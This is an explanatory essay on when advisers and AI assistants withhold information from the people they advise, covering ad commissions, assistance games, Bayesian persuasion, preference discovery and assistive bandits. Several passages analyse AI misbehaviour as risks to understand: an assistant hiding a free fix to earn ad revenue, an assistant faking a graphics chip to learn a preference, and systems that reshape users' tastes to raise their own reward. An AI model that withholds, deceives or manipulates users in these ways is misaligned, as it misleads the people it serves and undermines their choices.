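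Such accuracy is plausible for televisions, where the result depends on a few features, but much less so for a career change or a course of treatment. The simulator may also share the assistant's mistakes, especially if both are the same model. If both overrate expensive funds, for example, advice to buy them would succeed in every simulation, and the assistant would get even less correction than the Canadian advisers got from their own portfolios.

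Waiting for real results avoids these errors but takes time. Suppose a decision's benefits could continue indefinitely and each month counts 10% less than the one before. A rating after one year then misses up to 0.9¹² = 28% of the possible total, and a rating after two years misses up to 8%. Within those two years, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

Good and bad luck cancel out over enough users, but luck still slows learning. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between advice that works 55% of the time and advice that works 50% of the time, a developer needs about 1,560 results for each.

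Luck distorts the advice if the rating doesn't reflect the size of the gain or loss. Suppose users press thumbs-up whenever an investment makes money. One investment has a 90% chance of gaining $100 and a 10% chance of losing $5,000, for an average loss of $410. Another has a 60% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 40% chance of losing $100, for an average gain of $560. Training on these ratings would favour the first investment because it makes money more often.

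Missing reports can do more harm than luck, because the advice itself may affect who reports. Suppose clear advice works for 60% of users, and 30% of users report back whether or not it worked. Vague advice works for 40%, and 30% of those users report back, but the users it fails blame themselves and report nothing. If a success counts as 1, a failure as −1 and silence as 0, clear advice averages 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06 per user and vague advice averages 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Leaving out the silent users increases the vague advice's lead, because every report on it is positive.

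More reports of the same kind would not help. A developer would do better to choose a small random sample of users in advance and follow up with nearly all of them, or to use records, such as refunds, that don't depend on users replying.

### When the provider earns from the answer

A provider with perfect information about users' results still might not train on those results alone. Advertising became a substantial source of income for AI assistants in 2026. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Within 200 days, the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26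 new countries*. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to infer what a user wants from several turns of conversation, then auctions sponsored placements to advertisers.

If commissions influence how a provider trains its assistant, or which version it releases, the objective becomes a share *c* of the user's payoff plus a commission *b* on each click or sale. As with a human adviser, the assistant then has a reason to withhold information only if it would save the user less than *b*/*c*. If a click earns the provider $1 and the objective counts each dollar of benefit to the user as one cent, this threshold is $100. Suppose a user could fix a slow laptop for free by clearing the disk. The assistant mentions this if the user would otherwise waste $600 on a new laptop, but not if they would waste $60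 on an accessory.

Keeping ads visibly separate from answers doesn't remove this incentive, because a user who knows about the free fix is less likely to click on an ad beside the answer. Advertising income stops acting like a commission only if the provider ignores it both in training and in choosing between versions. Rewarding time spent in conversation works much like an hourly fee, since an assistant can gain by spreading one useful answer over five messages. Subscriptions are closer to a flat fee, though a provider that depends on renewals still has a reason to please its users.

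Clicks and sales also give training a much clearer signal than users' results do. A provider can record a click within seconds, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools to help businesses measure the effect of their ads. The provider may not learn whether the product suited the user until months later, if ever. Training could therefore teach the assistant more about selling than about helping, even if the objective gives the user's payoff a large weight.

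Early research on ads in chatbots looked mainly at the quality of answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that instructing models to include ads lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%. Such tests can miss when an answer leaves out a cheaper alternative, since the answer can still be accurate.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studied sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that asking for a comparison table, in about twenty words, was enough to defeat them. The table shows the user the sponsored option next to the ones a single recommendation would leave out. This did not work for harmful sponsored products, which the paper considers a matter for policy because educating users doesn't solve the problem.

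Sponsors can also influence an assistant whose developer earns nothing from them. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside tools that insert ads into the material an AI agent receives during a task. An objective without a commission doesn't protect the user if the assistant trusts that material without question.

Outsiders have trouble measuring any of this. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by popular chatbots, notes that the same request can return different products each time. It also argues that auditors should test the websites shoppers use instead of the companies' programming interfaces. To detect a small effect of sponsorship, an auditor would need thousands of answers, half of them generated with the sponsorship turned off, which usually only the provider can do.

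## When an adviser with the same goals should still withhold

An adviser that shares a person's utility and beliefs always wants the same disclosure policy as the person, but that policy isn't necessarily full disclosure. Withholding something may be better if the adviser can't say everything it knows, if the person makes mistakes with the information, or if the information itself affects the person's well-being. An adviser that also acts on the person's behalf has another reason to care what the person sees, because it can learn what the person wants from their choices.

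### A shared reward that only the person knows

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but the assistant has to infer from the person's behaviour how that reward depends on what happens. Emmons and colleagues study games in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the environment. They ask whether the assistant ever obstructs the person's view when the two follow the pair of policies that earns the highest expected reward.

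The paper calls an action *observation-interfering* if the assistant had an alternative that would have changed the environment in the same way and earned the same immediate reward, but shown the person more. Here "more" means more informative in Blackwell's sense, so what the person sees is a garbling of what the alternative would have shown. The paper avoids the word "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities after interference, though with less certainty.

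Training an assistant on ratings gives it a reason to hide errors, and a shared reward can remove that reason. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The person can do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant first turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best policy is to turn logging on. More generally, Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with what the person observes if it has no private information, meaning that the person's own observations reveal everything the assistant observes.

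### Hiding options to show which ones work

An assistant may need to interfere if it knows something it can't say. Suppose a person asks a computer for the available versions of CUDA, a software library for graphics chips, and then installs one. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the machine's other software, but all it can do is remove versions from the list. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a person who sees all five has a 40% chance of picking a compatible one. If the assistant removes the other three, any version the person picks will be compatible. In every optimal pair of policies for this game, the assistant interferes.

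Each removal destroys some information, since the person can no longer tell whether a missing version is available. But someone who knows the assistant's rule can learn from the list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which applies to whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the environment would give more information to a person who knew which policy the assistant was using. Filtering the list doesn't interfere in this sense, because the filtered list shows which versions are compatible and the full list doesn't.

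Every assistance game provably has an optimal pair of policies without this second kind of interference. The proof extends Blackwell's argument that a better-informed person can always imitate a worse-informed one. The second definition can count inaction as interference. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked could show this by visibly trying the handle, so if it doesn't try, it withholds that fact.

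The assistant also doesn't need to remove versions if it can tell the person which ones are compatible. When communication from the assistant to the person is free and unlimited, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because reading takes time, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

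### Changing a choice to learn a preference

The assistant may also interfere because the person knows something the assistant needs to know. Suppose a person must pick one of two computers on a shared cluster. Both rely on ordinary processors, one from Intel and one from AMD, and getting the preferred brand is worth 1. Later the assistant must choose for the person between a computer with an ordinary processor and one with a graphics chip. Choosing the type the person prefers is worth 10, but the assistant doesn't know which type that is.

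If the assistant doesn't interfere with the first choice, the person picks their preferred brand and gets 1. The assistant then has to guess for the later choice, which is worth 5 on average if both preferences are equally likely, for a total of 6. The assistant could instead make one of the two computers look as if it had a graphics chip. The person's pick would reveal the preference the assistant needs to know for its later choice. The person gets their preferred brand only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always right, and the total is 10.5.

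The person could convey the same information by picking the first computer to mean "graphics chip" and the second to mean "ordinary processor". This also earns 10.5, but Emmons and colleagues think it is implausible because the person and the assistant would have to agree on the code, and the person would have to ignore their own preference between the computers. Letting the assistant send messages doesn't solve the problem, because the person has the information the assistant lacks. But Emmons and colleagues prove that with free communication in both directions, some optimal pair of policies lets the person pick what they like best while the assistant doesn't interfere under either definition.

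Emmons and colleagues agree that an assistant with only one decision to make should ask the person, but they have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden. Even so, this kind of interference is harder to defend than the filtered list. The list only leaves facts out, but the altered choice shows the person a graphics chip that doesn't exist.

### When more detail leads to worse choices

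People's mistakes can justify withholding even if neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. If one of two options is worth *d* more than the other, the person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*d*)), where a higher β means fewer mistakes.

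Suppose someone has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the manual, which gives the better setting and its value, or a summary that gives only the better setting. With β = 1, a reader of the manual chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1. The average payoff is (7 × 0.999 + 1 × 0.731)/2, or about 3.86. A reader of the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average payoff of about 3.93.

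The summary's advantage is less than 2%, and it reverses for people who make more mistakes.

| β | Average payoff with the manual | Average payoff with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

People who choose almost at random benefit from the manual because it makes them more accurate when a lot is at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any single decision, extra information does no harm if β is low enough. If β is high enough, extra information does harm whenever it changes how much better the best option is but never which option is best.

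Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by noting that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation doesn't include misreading. The manual does worse only because readers learn from it when little is at stake, and the model assumes they then choose less accurately. Better communication wouldn't help, since the extra knowledge causes the mistakes. The case for the summary therefore depends on how real people err, a question Emmons and colleagues leave to future work.

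### How much to hide

An assistant can convey a fact by hiding an option, but this can prevent the person from using other facts. To study this, Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing one of five products. Each product has two random scores between 0 and 1 and is worth their sum. The person sees only the first scores, and the assistant sees some or all of the second scores. The assistant can't reveal its scores but can hide products. It does best to hide the products with the lowest second scores, counting any score it doesn't know as 0.5.

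The average payoffs are easy to calculate for a person who always picks the highest first score on view.

| Products hidden | Assistant knows no second scores | Assistant knows all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

An assistant that knows nothing can only do harm by hiding products, but one that knows the second score of all five products should hide two or three. If it hides four, it makes the choice itself and makes no use of what the person knows. If the two could pool their scores, the average would be 1.48, which is higher than hiding any number of products achieves.

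The simulations ran 30,000 trials for each setting and included people who make mistakes. The more scores the assistant knew, the more products it should have hidden. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, even if it knew only two scores.

### People who care what they believe

Lipnowski and Mathevet drop the assumption that information matters only as a guide to action. They distinguish between disliking information for its own sake and disliking it on balance. A speaker about to give a talk may not want to hear about typos in the slides, but if there were still time to fix them, the speaker would want to know.

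In one example, a person estimates the probability of an event and loses the square of the error. The person also enjoys uncertainty, which is worth *kp*(1 − *p*) at a posterior of *p*. The best estimate is *p*, which gives an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*), so the person's well-being is (*k* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*). This is convex if *k* is below 1 and concave if *k* is above 1. Someone with a *k* of 0.9 dislikes information for its own sake but is still best off knowing everything.

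Partial disclosure can be best if the person can't fully act on bad news. Suppose a patient is ill with probability 0.4 and chooses how strong a treatment to take. The ideal strength is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, but the strongest available is 0.6. If *k* is 0.5625, Lipnowski and Mathevet's formula gives the best policy, which is shown in the last row.

| Doctor's policy | Patient's average well-being |
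|---|---|
| Silence | −0.105 |
| Full disclosure | −0.064 |
| Recommend the strongest treatment to every ill patient and one healthy patient in six | −0.055 |

The doctor can't report only good news and otherwise stay silent, because patients would then infer from silence that they are ill. Instead, the doctor recommends treatment to some healthy patients as well, so everyone who hears that recommendation still has a 20% chance of being well.

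This policy requires the doctor to commit in advance, even though the doctor and patient want the same thing. A doctor who already knows that a patient is healthy would rather say so, because that spares the patient both the treatment and the worry. If doctors always did this, any patient advised to get treatment would know they were ill, which amounts to full disclosure. Lipnowski and Mathevet think commitment is realistic when a regulator sets the disclosure rule, or when patients have a right to their results and the doctor can choose only which tests to run.

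Temptation is another reason to withhold. Suppose a client can invest some money, which is worth 0.5, or spend it on a holiday, which has no lasting value. Resisting the holiday takes self-control, which lowers the client's welfare by 2*q* − 1 if the probability *q* of good weather is above one half and by nothing otherwise. If *q* is 0.6 and the adviser says nothing, the client invests and gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Under full disclosure, the client takes the holiday in good weather and invests in bad weather, for an average of 0.2. The adviser does best to reveal good weather one-third of the time it occurs and otherwise say nothing. The client then takes the holiday 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, *q* falls to one half and the client invests without needing self-control, which raises the average to 0.4. Facts about the investment's return don't add to the temptation, so the adviser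 should disclose them all.

### Advisers who start from different beliefs

An adviser and the person they advise can want the same outcome but disagree about what is likely. This disagreement gives the adviser no reason to withhold if they can reveal the state itself, and the same holds when the adviser has a share in the person's outcome. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives a general condition for full disclosure to be optimal when starting beliefs differ, and identical utilities always satisfy it.

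Most evidence is less conclusive, and an adviser who honestly disagrees with the client may then withhold it. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who may or may not have found evidence, and who can hide it but not fake it. Suppose a client expects a fund to match the market, while the adviser expects it to beat the market by 1 percentage point. Their beliefs are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The adviser has an even chance of holding a study whose error also has a variance of 1, so after seeing it, each of them would settle halfway between their earlier opinion and the study's result. The client invests in proportion to the return they expect.

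If the study gives −1, the client would move to −0.5, but the adviser thinks the right answer is 0. A client who hears nothing suspects the adviser is hiding a bad result, and in equilibrium expects about −0.15. The adviser thinks this is closer to the truth than −0.5, so he hides the study. By the same reasoning, he hides every result between about −2.3 and −0.3. He discloses worse results because even he thinks silence would leave the client too optimistic.

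Disagreement also has a benefit, because it makes the adviser more eager to look for evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, when two people disagree, each expects better information to move the other towards their own view. Che and Kartik conclude that a client choosing among equally able advisers does best with one who disagrees with them at least slightly.

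Impatience can also limit disclosure when evidence arrives gradually. In *Strategic Research Funding* (Escudé and Sinander, 2019), a planner decides how long to fund public research into climate change. If the planner shares the public's preferences but not its beliefs, a patient planner funds research until the truth is clear, but an impatient one may stop as soon as the public supports action, because further findings might weaken that support.

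An adviser who filters information may in effect make the person's decision for them, so the person also has to decide how far to trust the filter. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that being willing to hand over any decision to someone with the same values is rational only if you would always defer to their expectations on learning them. A person who trusts an adviser only on some subjects should therefore limit the filter to those subjects.

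### Telling the motives apart

Outsiders may be unable to tell benevolent withholding from self-interested withholding. A doctor who earns a fee for each treatment might also recommend it to one healthy patient in six, and a sponsored assistant might hide the same three products as a helpful one. Che and Kartik prove that the two kinds of withholding can match exactly. Suppose a second adviser agrees with the client about the fund but, for selfish reasons, always wants the client to invest as if the return were 0.5 points higher than the evidence supports. If this adviser is as likely to have a study as the sincerely optimistic adviser, both hide the same results.

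The two advisers respond differently to better evidence. If the variance of the study's error were only one ninth, the optimist's view after reading it would differ from the client's by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the optimist would hide much less. The selfish adviser would still want the extra 0.5. An adviser who keeps hiding nearly conclusive evidence therefore probably has a stake in the decision.

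The optimist also looks harder for evidence than the selfish adviser does. If the client is sure to see any study, obtaining one is worth 0.5 to the selfish adviser, because it halves the variance. The optimist gains the same 0.5, plus 0.75 because the study reduces the squared disagreement with the client from 1 to 0.25.

The theorems about assistance games suggest other tests. If an assistant removes versions from a list only because it can't explain compatibility, it should stop once it can add a note. If it still removes them, it may be saving the user time or serving someone else. Emmons and colleagues suggest telling users when an assistant interferes and letting them override it. A developer could also turn the filter off for randomly chosen users and compare their results with everyone else's. This would show whether the filter helps users, but not whether it also helps a sponsor.

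A more direct test is to remove the adviser's stake and leave everything else the same. Some Chinese doctors stopped prescribing antibiotics when students said they would buy their drugs elsewhere, so those doctors had not been withholding the truth for the students' benefit.

Researchers could also describe a disclosure policy to people before they know their own case, and ask whether they would prefer full disclosure. Clients would reject the commission-only adviser's 60% policy, which gives them 0.7 instead of 1. Patients like the one in the example would accept the doctor's policy, which gives them −0.055 instead of −0.064. But clients would reject the sincerely optimistic adviser's policy too, because given their own beliefs, they would expect the hidden studies to improve their decisions. The test can therefore show that a policy fails the people it is meant to serve, but not whether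 the adviser is selfish.

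## People who are still discovering what they want

Asking people whether they would accept a disclosure policy assumes that they know what they want. Someone choosing a sport, a career or a style of music often has to find out by trying things. A person's *taste parameter*, such as how much they would enjoy skiing, determines their utility function. In the milder case, this parameter never changes, but the person doesn't know it at first.

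Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, use *preference discovery* to mean finding out about a preference one already has. Their example is someone who finds the idea of raw fish unappealing, then tries sushi and likes it. With an *acquired taste*, repeated exposure changes the preference itself. Skiing can look like an acquired taste because it often frightens and frustrates beginners, but Chapman and Gneezy count it as discovery, since practice gives people the skill they need to find out that they like it.

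### Tastes as part of the state

The shared-utility result still holds if the state includes the taste parameter θ. Let the state be (*s*, θ), where *s* covers the facts about the options. The person now chooses repeatedly, so a *plan* replaces the single action. A plan specifies what to choose in each round, given everything the person has experienced so far. Let *U* be the person's total utility over all rounds, and let the adviser's payoff be *cU* + *k*, as before.

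The earlier proof then applies unchanged, because it doesn't depend on whether the state describes the world or the person. Full disclosure is therefore optimal. This holds even if the person learns from later experience, since each plan already includes a response to that experience.

The adviser does best to share even uncertain information about the person's taste, such as that four in five people with similar habits come to enjoy skiing. This requires the adviser's reward to cover the same rounds as the person's utility, with the same weights.

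### When the reward comes too early

Suppose someone will spend ten weekends either walking or skiing. Walking is always worth 5. For half of all people, skiing is worth 2 the first time and 8 every time after that. For the other half, it is always worth 2. The adviser knows which group the person belongs to, but the person doesn't.

Ten weekends of walking are worth 50 in total. Someone who takes to skiing can get 74, with 2 from the first day and 8 from each of the other nine. The first day feels the same to everyone, so an uninformed person has to ski twice to find out whether they take to it. If they don't, they return to walking and end up with 44. If the probability of taking to it is *p*, trying skiing is worth 44 + 30*p*, so they try it if *p* is above 0.2.

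| Disclosure policy | Average first reaction | Average total over ten weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 2 | 59 |
| Full disclosure | 3.5 | 62 |
| "Walk" to everyone who would never take to skiing, and to one in four who would | 3.875 | 59 |

An adviser rewarded for the total discloses everything. If the reward depends only on the first reaction, the adviser wants as many people as possible to walk on the first weekend, and the last policy achieves this. People who hear "walk" have exactly a 0.2 chance of taking to skiing, which is just low enough that they avoid it. Like the commission-only adviser's 60% policy, this advice doesn't benefit the person, who would also average 59 if the adviser said nothing. This adviser earns no commission and is rewarded only by the person's honest reaction.

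A reward covering three weekends would fix this, since skiing is then worth 18 to those who take to it and walking 15. In general, if the first *n* tries are worth 2 and later ones 8, the reward has to cover more than 2*n* rounds. For someone who would need two years of violin practice before enjoying it, the reward has to cover more than four years.

An adviser whose only objective is accuracy can be just as short-sighted. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that chooses which test results a doctor sees. In the paper's example, the doctor gives far too much weight to the most informative of three tests, but would learn its true weight by using it once. Showing all three produces an average squared error of 0.2525 for the first patient and none after that. Leaving out the misread test produces 0.0925 for the first patient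 and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns to read it. An algorithm that minimizes total error therefore leaves the test out if it counts only one or two patients, but shows it if it counts three or more. Noti and colleagues prove that an algorithm that gives enough weight to future patients always chooses the most informative tests.

### Why the person needs reasons

When a person makes only one choice, an adviser can replace any message with the name of the action it leads to without making anyone worse off. This is no longer true if the person has to choose again without further advice.

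Suppose the slopes are icy this weekend, so someone who would take to skiing should start next weekend, for a total of 71. An adviser who speaks only once could say "walk this weekend" both to them and to people who would never take to skiing. Both should walk, so leaving out the reason does no harm that weekend. But with nine weekends left, skiing is worth trying only if the chance of taking to it is above 2/9. If fewer than 2/9 of the people who hear "walk this weekend" would take to skiing, none of them will ever try it, and those who would have enjoyed it lose 21. The adviser can prevent this loss by adding "because of the ice" when speaking to those who would take to skiing.

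The adviser could instead recommend a whole plan, but if each outing can go well or badly, a plan for ten weekends has to cover 1,023 situations. A reason is shorter and also helps with choices the plan leaves out. The adviser could also make a new recommendation every weekend, though it would then need to know how each outing went.

People may not learn much from a recommendation, even when it comes with an explanation. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) reports three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice. When they got a recommendation with an explanation, they made better decisions but learned nothing, even if they had made their own choice first. They learned only when they got an explanation without a recommendation and had to reach the decision themselves. An adviser that wants someone to choose well next time may therefore have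 to give the explanation and withhold the recommendation.

### Options that nobody tries

People who discover their tastes by trying things often stop too soon. In *Preference Discovery* (2019), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig gave 646 people online a budget to spend each round on bread and ten fictional fruits. Bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, but participants saw only a rough guess of it until they bought that fruit.

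Even with 20 rounds, only half the participants tried every fruit, and 86% tried nothing new in the last three rounds. About a third had tried everything that looked better than bread but had missed at least one fruit that really was better. Participants also became too pessimistic, underestimating values by about 2 points on average. When they overestimated a fruit, they bought it and learned its value, but they avoided fruits they underestimated and so never corrected those guesses. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a similar pattern, the *hot stove effect*, in which one bad experience makes someone avoid an option and never learn that it was better than it seemed.

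This is a serious problem for any objective based on results, because an option the person hasn't tried has no results. If an adviser says "keep walking" and the person gets 50, nothing in the record shows that they could have had 74. An adviser who knows that the person would come to like skiing still does worse by hiding it. But an adviser who wrongly thinks they wouldn't gets no sign of the mistake, and a developer who trains an assistant on results would count the advice as a success. Scoring rules don't help, since nobody can score the forecast "you would hate skiing" unless the person skis.

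A person can have steady habits without having found what they like. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) shows that a person's choices eventually become stable but may not match their true preferences.

People sometimes need a push to discover what they prefer. *The upside of London Tube strikes* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) reports that strikes on the London Underground in February 2014 forced many commuters to try new routes, and about one in 20 kept the new route afterwards. *The benefits of forced experimentation* (Rauch, Larcom and Willems) reports that the effect was stronger in areas where the Tube map is more distorted, which suggests that commuters had lacked good information about their options.

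An adviser rewarded with a share of someone's long-run utility has a reason to suggest such trials. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026), a study of doctors who learn from the tests an AI recommends, finds that an AI that doesn't vary its recommendations enough can do arbitrarily worse than one that varies them at first. Trials also supply results that would otherwise be missing, and an occasional disappointing weekend does most people little harm.

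### The assistive bandit

In a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard model of learning by trial and error, a player repeatedly chooses among options that pay random amounts, without knowing any option's average payout. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adds an assistant. In each round, the person suggests an option based on their experience so far, and the assistant picks that option or another. The person then observes the reward, but the assistant doesn't. Both want the highest total reward, and *regret* measures how far they fall short of what they would get by taking the best option every time.

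The assistant starts with no knowledge of the person's tastes, so it has none to disclose. But it controls what the person finds out, because they learn only about the options it picks.

If the person already knows their tastes and suggests the best option more often than any other, the assistant can pick whatever they have suggested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays finite however long the game lasts. But the regret of a person learning alone grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

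The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose a new option disappoints at first, and the person always suggests whatever has done best so far. They keep suggesting the familiar option, the assistant keeps picking it, and neither ever finds out whether the new one is better. The assistant can prevent this by trying every option on a schedule, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise picking the most common suggestion. The average regret per round then falls to zero, as long as the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far.

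The people who learn best alone aren't always the easiest to help. Suppose each option gives a reward of 1 or 0, and a person repeats the last option if the reward was 1 and otherwise switches at random. Alone, this person never stops returning to bad options. But the assistant can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion the person makes, so it can do as well as the best possible learner who sees the rewards directly.

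Chan and colleagues also prove that no assistant can keep its probability of picking a wrong option to *f* or less unless the person's suggestions carry at least (1 − *f*) log₂ *N* − 1 bits of information about which of the *N* options is best. With 16 options and an error rate of 10%, that is 2.6 bits.

In their experiments, simulated people chose among four options in each of 50 rounds, with each option giving a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner, and another to assist someone who already knew the best option and only occasionally chose another by mistake. The figures below show how much each assistant changed the total reward.

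| How the simulated person learns | Assistant trained for that kind of learner | Assistant trained for someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually suggests the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Suggests each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising but uncertain options, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
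| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four cases out of five, an assistant that assumed the learner already knew what they wanted was therefore worse than no assistant. Even the right assistant slightly hurt the near-optimal learner, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training. The person who switched after every 0 ended with a regret of 3.5 with help, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy.

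In another version, the assistant could either pick an option itself or let the person choose. It learned to try all the options evenly at first, then watch what the person chose, then stick with the apparent favourite. When the researchers trained it for someone who already knew what they wanted, it skipped the early trials.

All of these learners were simulated, and real people may learn differently. The model also assumes that an option's average reward never depends on past choices, which rules out the skiing example. If an assistant arranged only one trial of skiing, the person would go back to suggesting walks, because the average for skiing passes 5 only on the third try.

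### Learning from someone who is learning

Later work measures how much harder it is to infer tastes from a person who is still forming an opinion. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that sees only whether a user accepts each recommendation. The system needs about ten times as many recommendations to cut its chance of misidentifying the user's favourite from 10% to 1%, whereas one that saw how much the user enjoyed each item would need only about twice as many. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), the system's guarantee weakens steadily as the user learns more slowly, and disappears if the user never learns.

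Watching a good learner may reveal only their favourite option. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who always picks the same option might dislike all the others or like them just as much. An assistant that knows only the favourite can't suggest a replacement when that option is unavailable. If people make more mistakes between options of similar value, as in Boltzmann rationality, how often they choose each option reveals their other preferences too.

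In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to infer a learner's current beliefs about the options, and find that the inference becomes unreliable as the learner settles on one. An assistant therefore learns most while the person is still experimenting, which is also when their choices are worst.

In another extension, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), the assistant sees what kind of reward the person received, so it only has to learn how much they value each kind. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues had a robot plan its behaviour to help its operator learn more quickly how it works.

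A language model can help people discover their wishes by showing them examples. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with simulated users who wanted a piece of writing or a drawing. A user might start out wanting a poem about an animal, and only realize they want it to be about a pet, and then a cat, when the model suggests it or shows an example. The model earned one point for each wish the user discovered, and lost up to one point for a reply that was too long.

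Open questions such as "What kind of tone do you want?" don't help users who have no answer yet. When the researchers instructed an untrained Llama model to help with discovery, it mostly asked such questions, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. A Qwen model with the same instructions offered concrete options instead, and its score on creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training raised discovery by about 10% over the best alternatives. In a study with 75 people, users of the trained model were also more satisfied and spent less time.

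This reward still comes early, since it counts wishes as they appear and doesn't measure how pleased the user is with the result a month later. It also gives a trivial wish the same weight as an important one. The simulated users can discover only wishes they were already disposed to have. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have no such wishes at the start and may form them from whatever the assistant mentions, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

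## People whose wants are changed by the advice

When an assistant suggests a poem about a cat, the user may discover a wish they already had or form a new one. An existing wish is a fact about the user, and an adviser with a share in the user's long-run outcome does best to reveal it. But if the suggestion creates the wish, the adviser is changing the user's tastes rather than reporting them, and that share no longer guarantees full disclosure.

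### Where the proof fails

In the proof, the adviser's payoff was *cu* + *k*, where *k* could vary with the state but not with the person's action. *k* dropped out because no disclosure policy can change how often each state occurs. Fixed tastes are part of the state, so *k* can depend on them too. Suppose a ski resort pays an adviser 5 for every client who would enjoy skiing, whether or not the client skis. If half the clients would enjoy it, the expected bonus per client is 2.5 under every policy. But if the right message can give any client a taste for skiing, the adviser can raise the expected bonus to 5 by sending that message instead of the truth.

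The person's own utility can contain such a term, even if nobody pays a bonus. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system can either influence someone or leave them alone each day. By the person's original tastes, a day of being left alone is worth 5 and a day of being influenced is worth 0. Influence gives the person new tastes the next day, by which a day of being left alone is worth 25 and a day of being influenced is worth 20. The person prefers being left alone by 5 points under both sets of tastes, so the extra 20 doesn't affect any choice. If tastes were fixed, the extra 20 would be as harmless as a salary. But a system rewarded each day according to that day's tastes will influence the person every day except the last. Over ten days this earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, compared with 50 for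 leaving them alone.

The state-by-state argument fails for the same reason. A fully informed person takes the action that scores highest by their current tastes, but a different message might have given them tastes by which another action scores higher.

### One student, two sets of tastes

Suppose a student who wants to be a surgeon asks an adviser about medical school. Qualifying is worth 10 to the student and failing is worth 0. The chance of qualifying is 0.6, so medical school is worth 6. The alternative, a laboratory job, is worth 4. If the adviser tells the student everything it knows, the student's tastes stay the same and the student chooses medical school.

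The adviser could instead steer the student by dwelling, over several conversations, on the satisfactions of laboratory work and the strains of medicine, and leaving out the rest. Everything it said would be true, but the student would end up with different tastes.

| | Worth by the earlier tastes | Worth by the later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical school | 6 | 3 |
| Laboratory job | 4 | 7 |

An adviser with a full share in the student's utility may still steer the student instead of disclosing information. It steers if its payoff is based on the student's final tastes, because steering gives it 7 and disclosing gives it 6. If its payoff is based on the student's original tastes, steering gives it only 4, so it discloses and gets 6.

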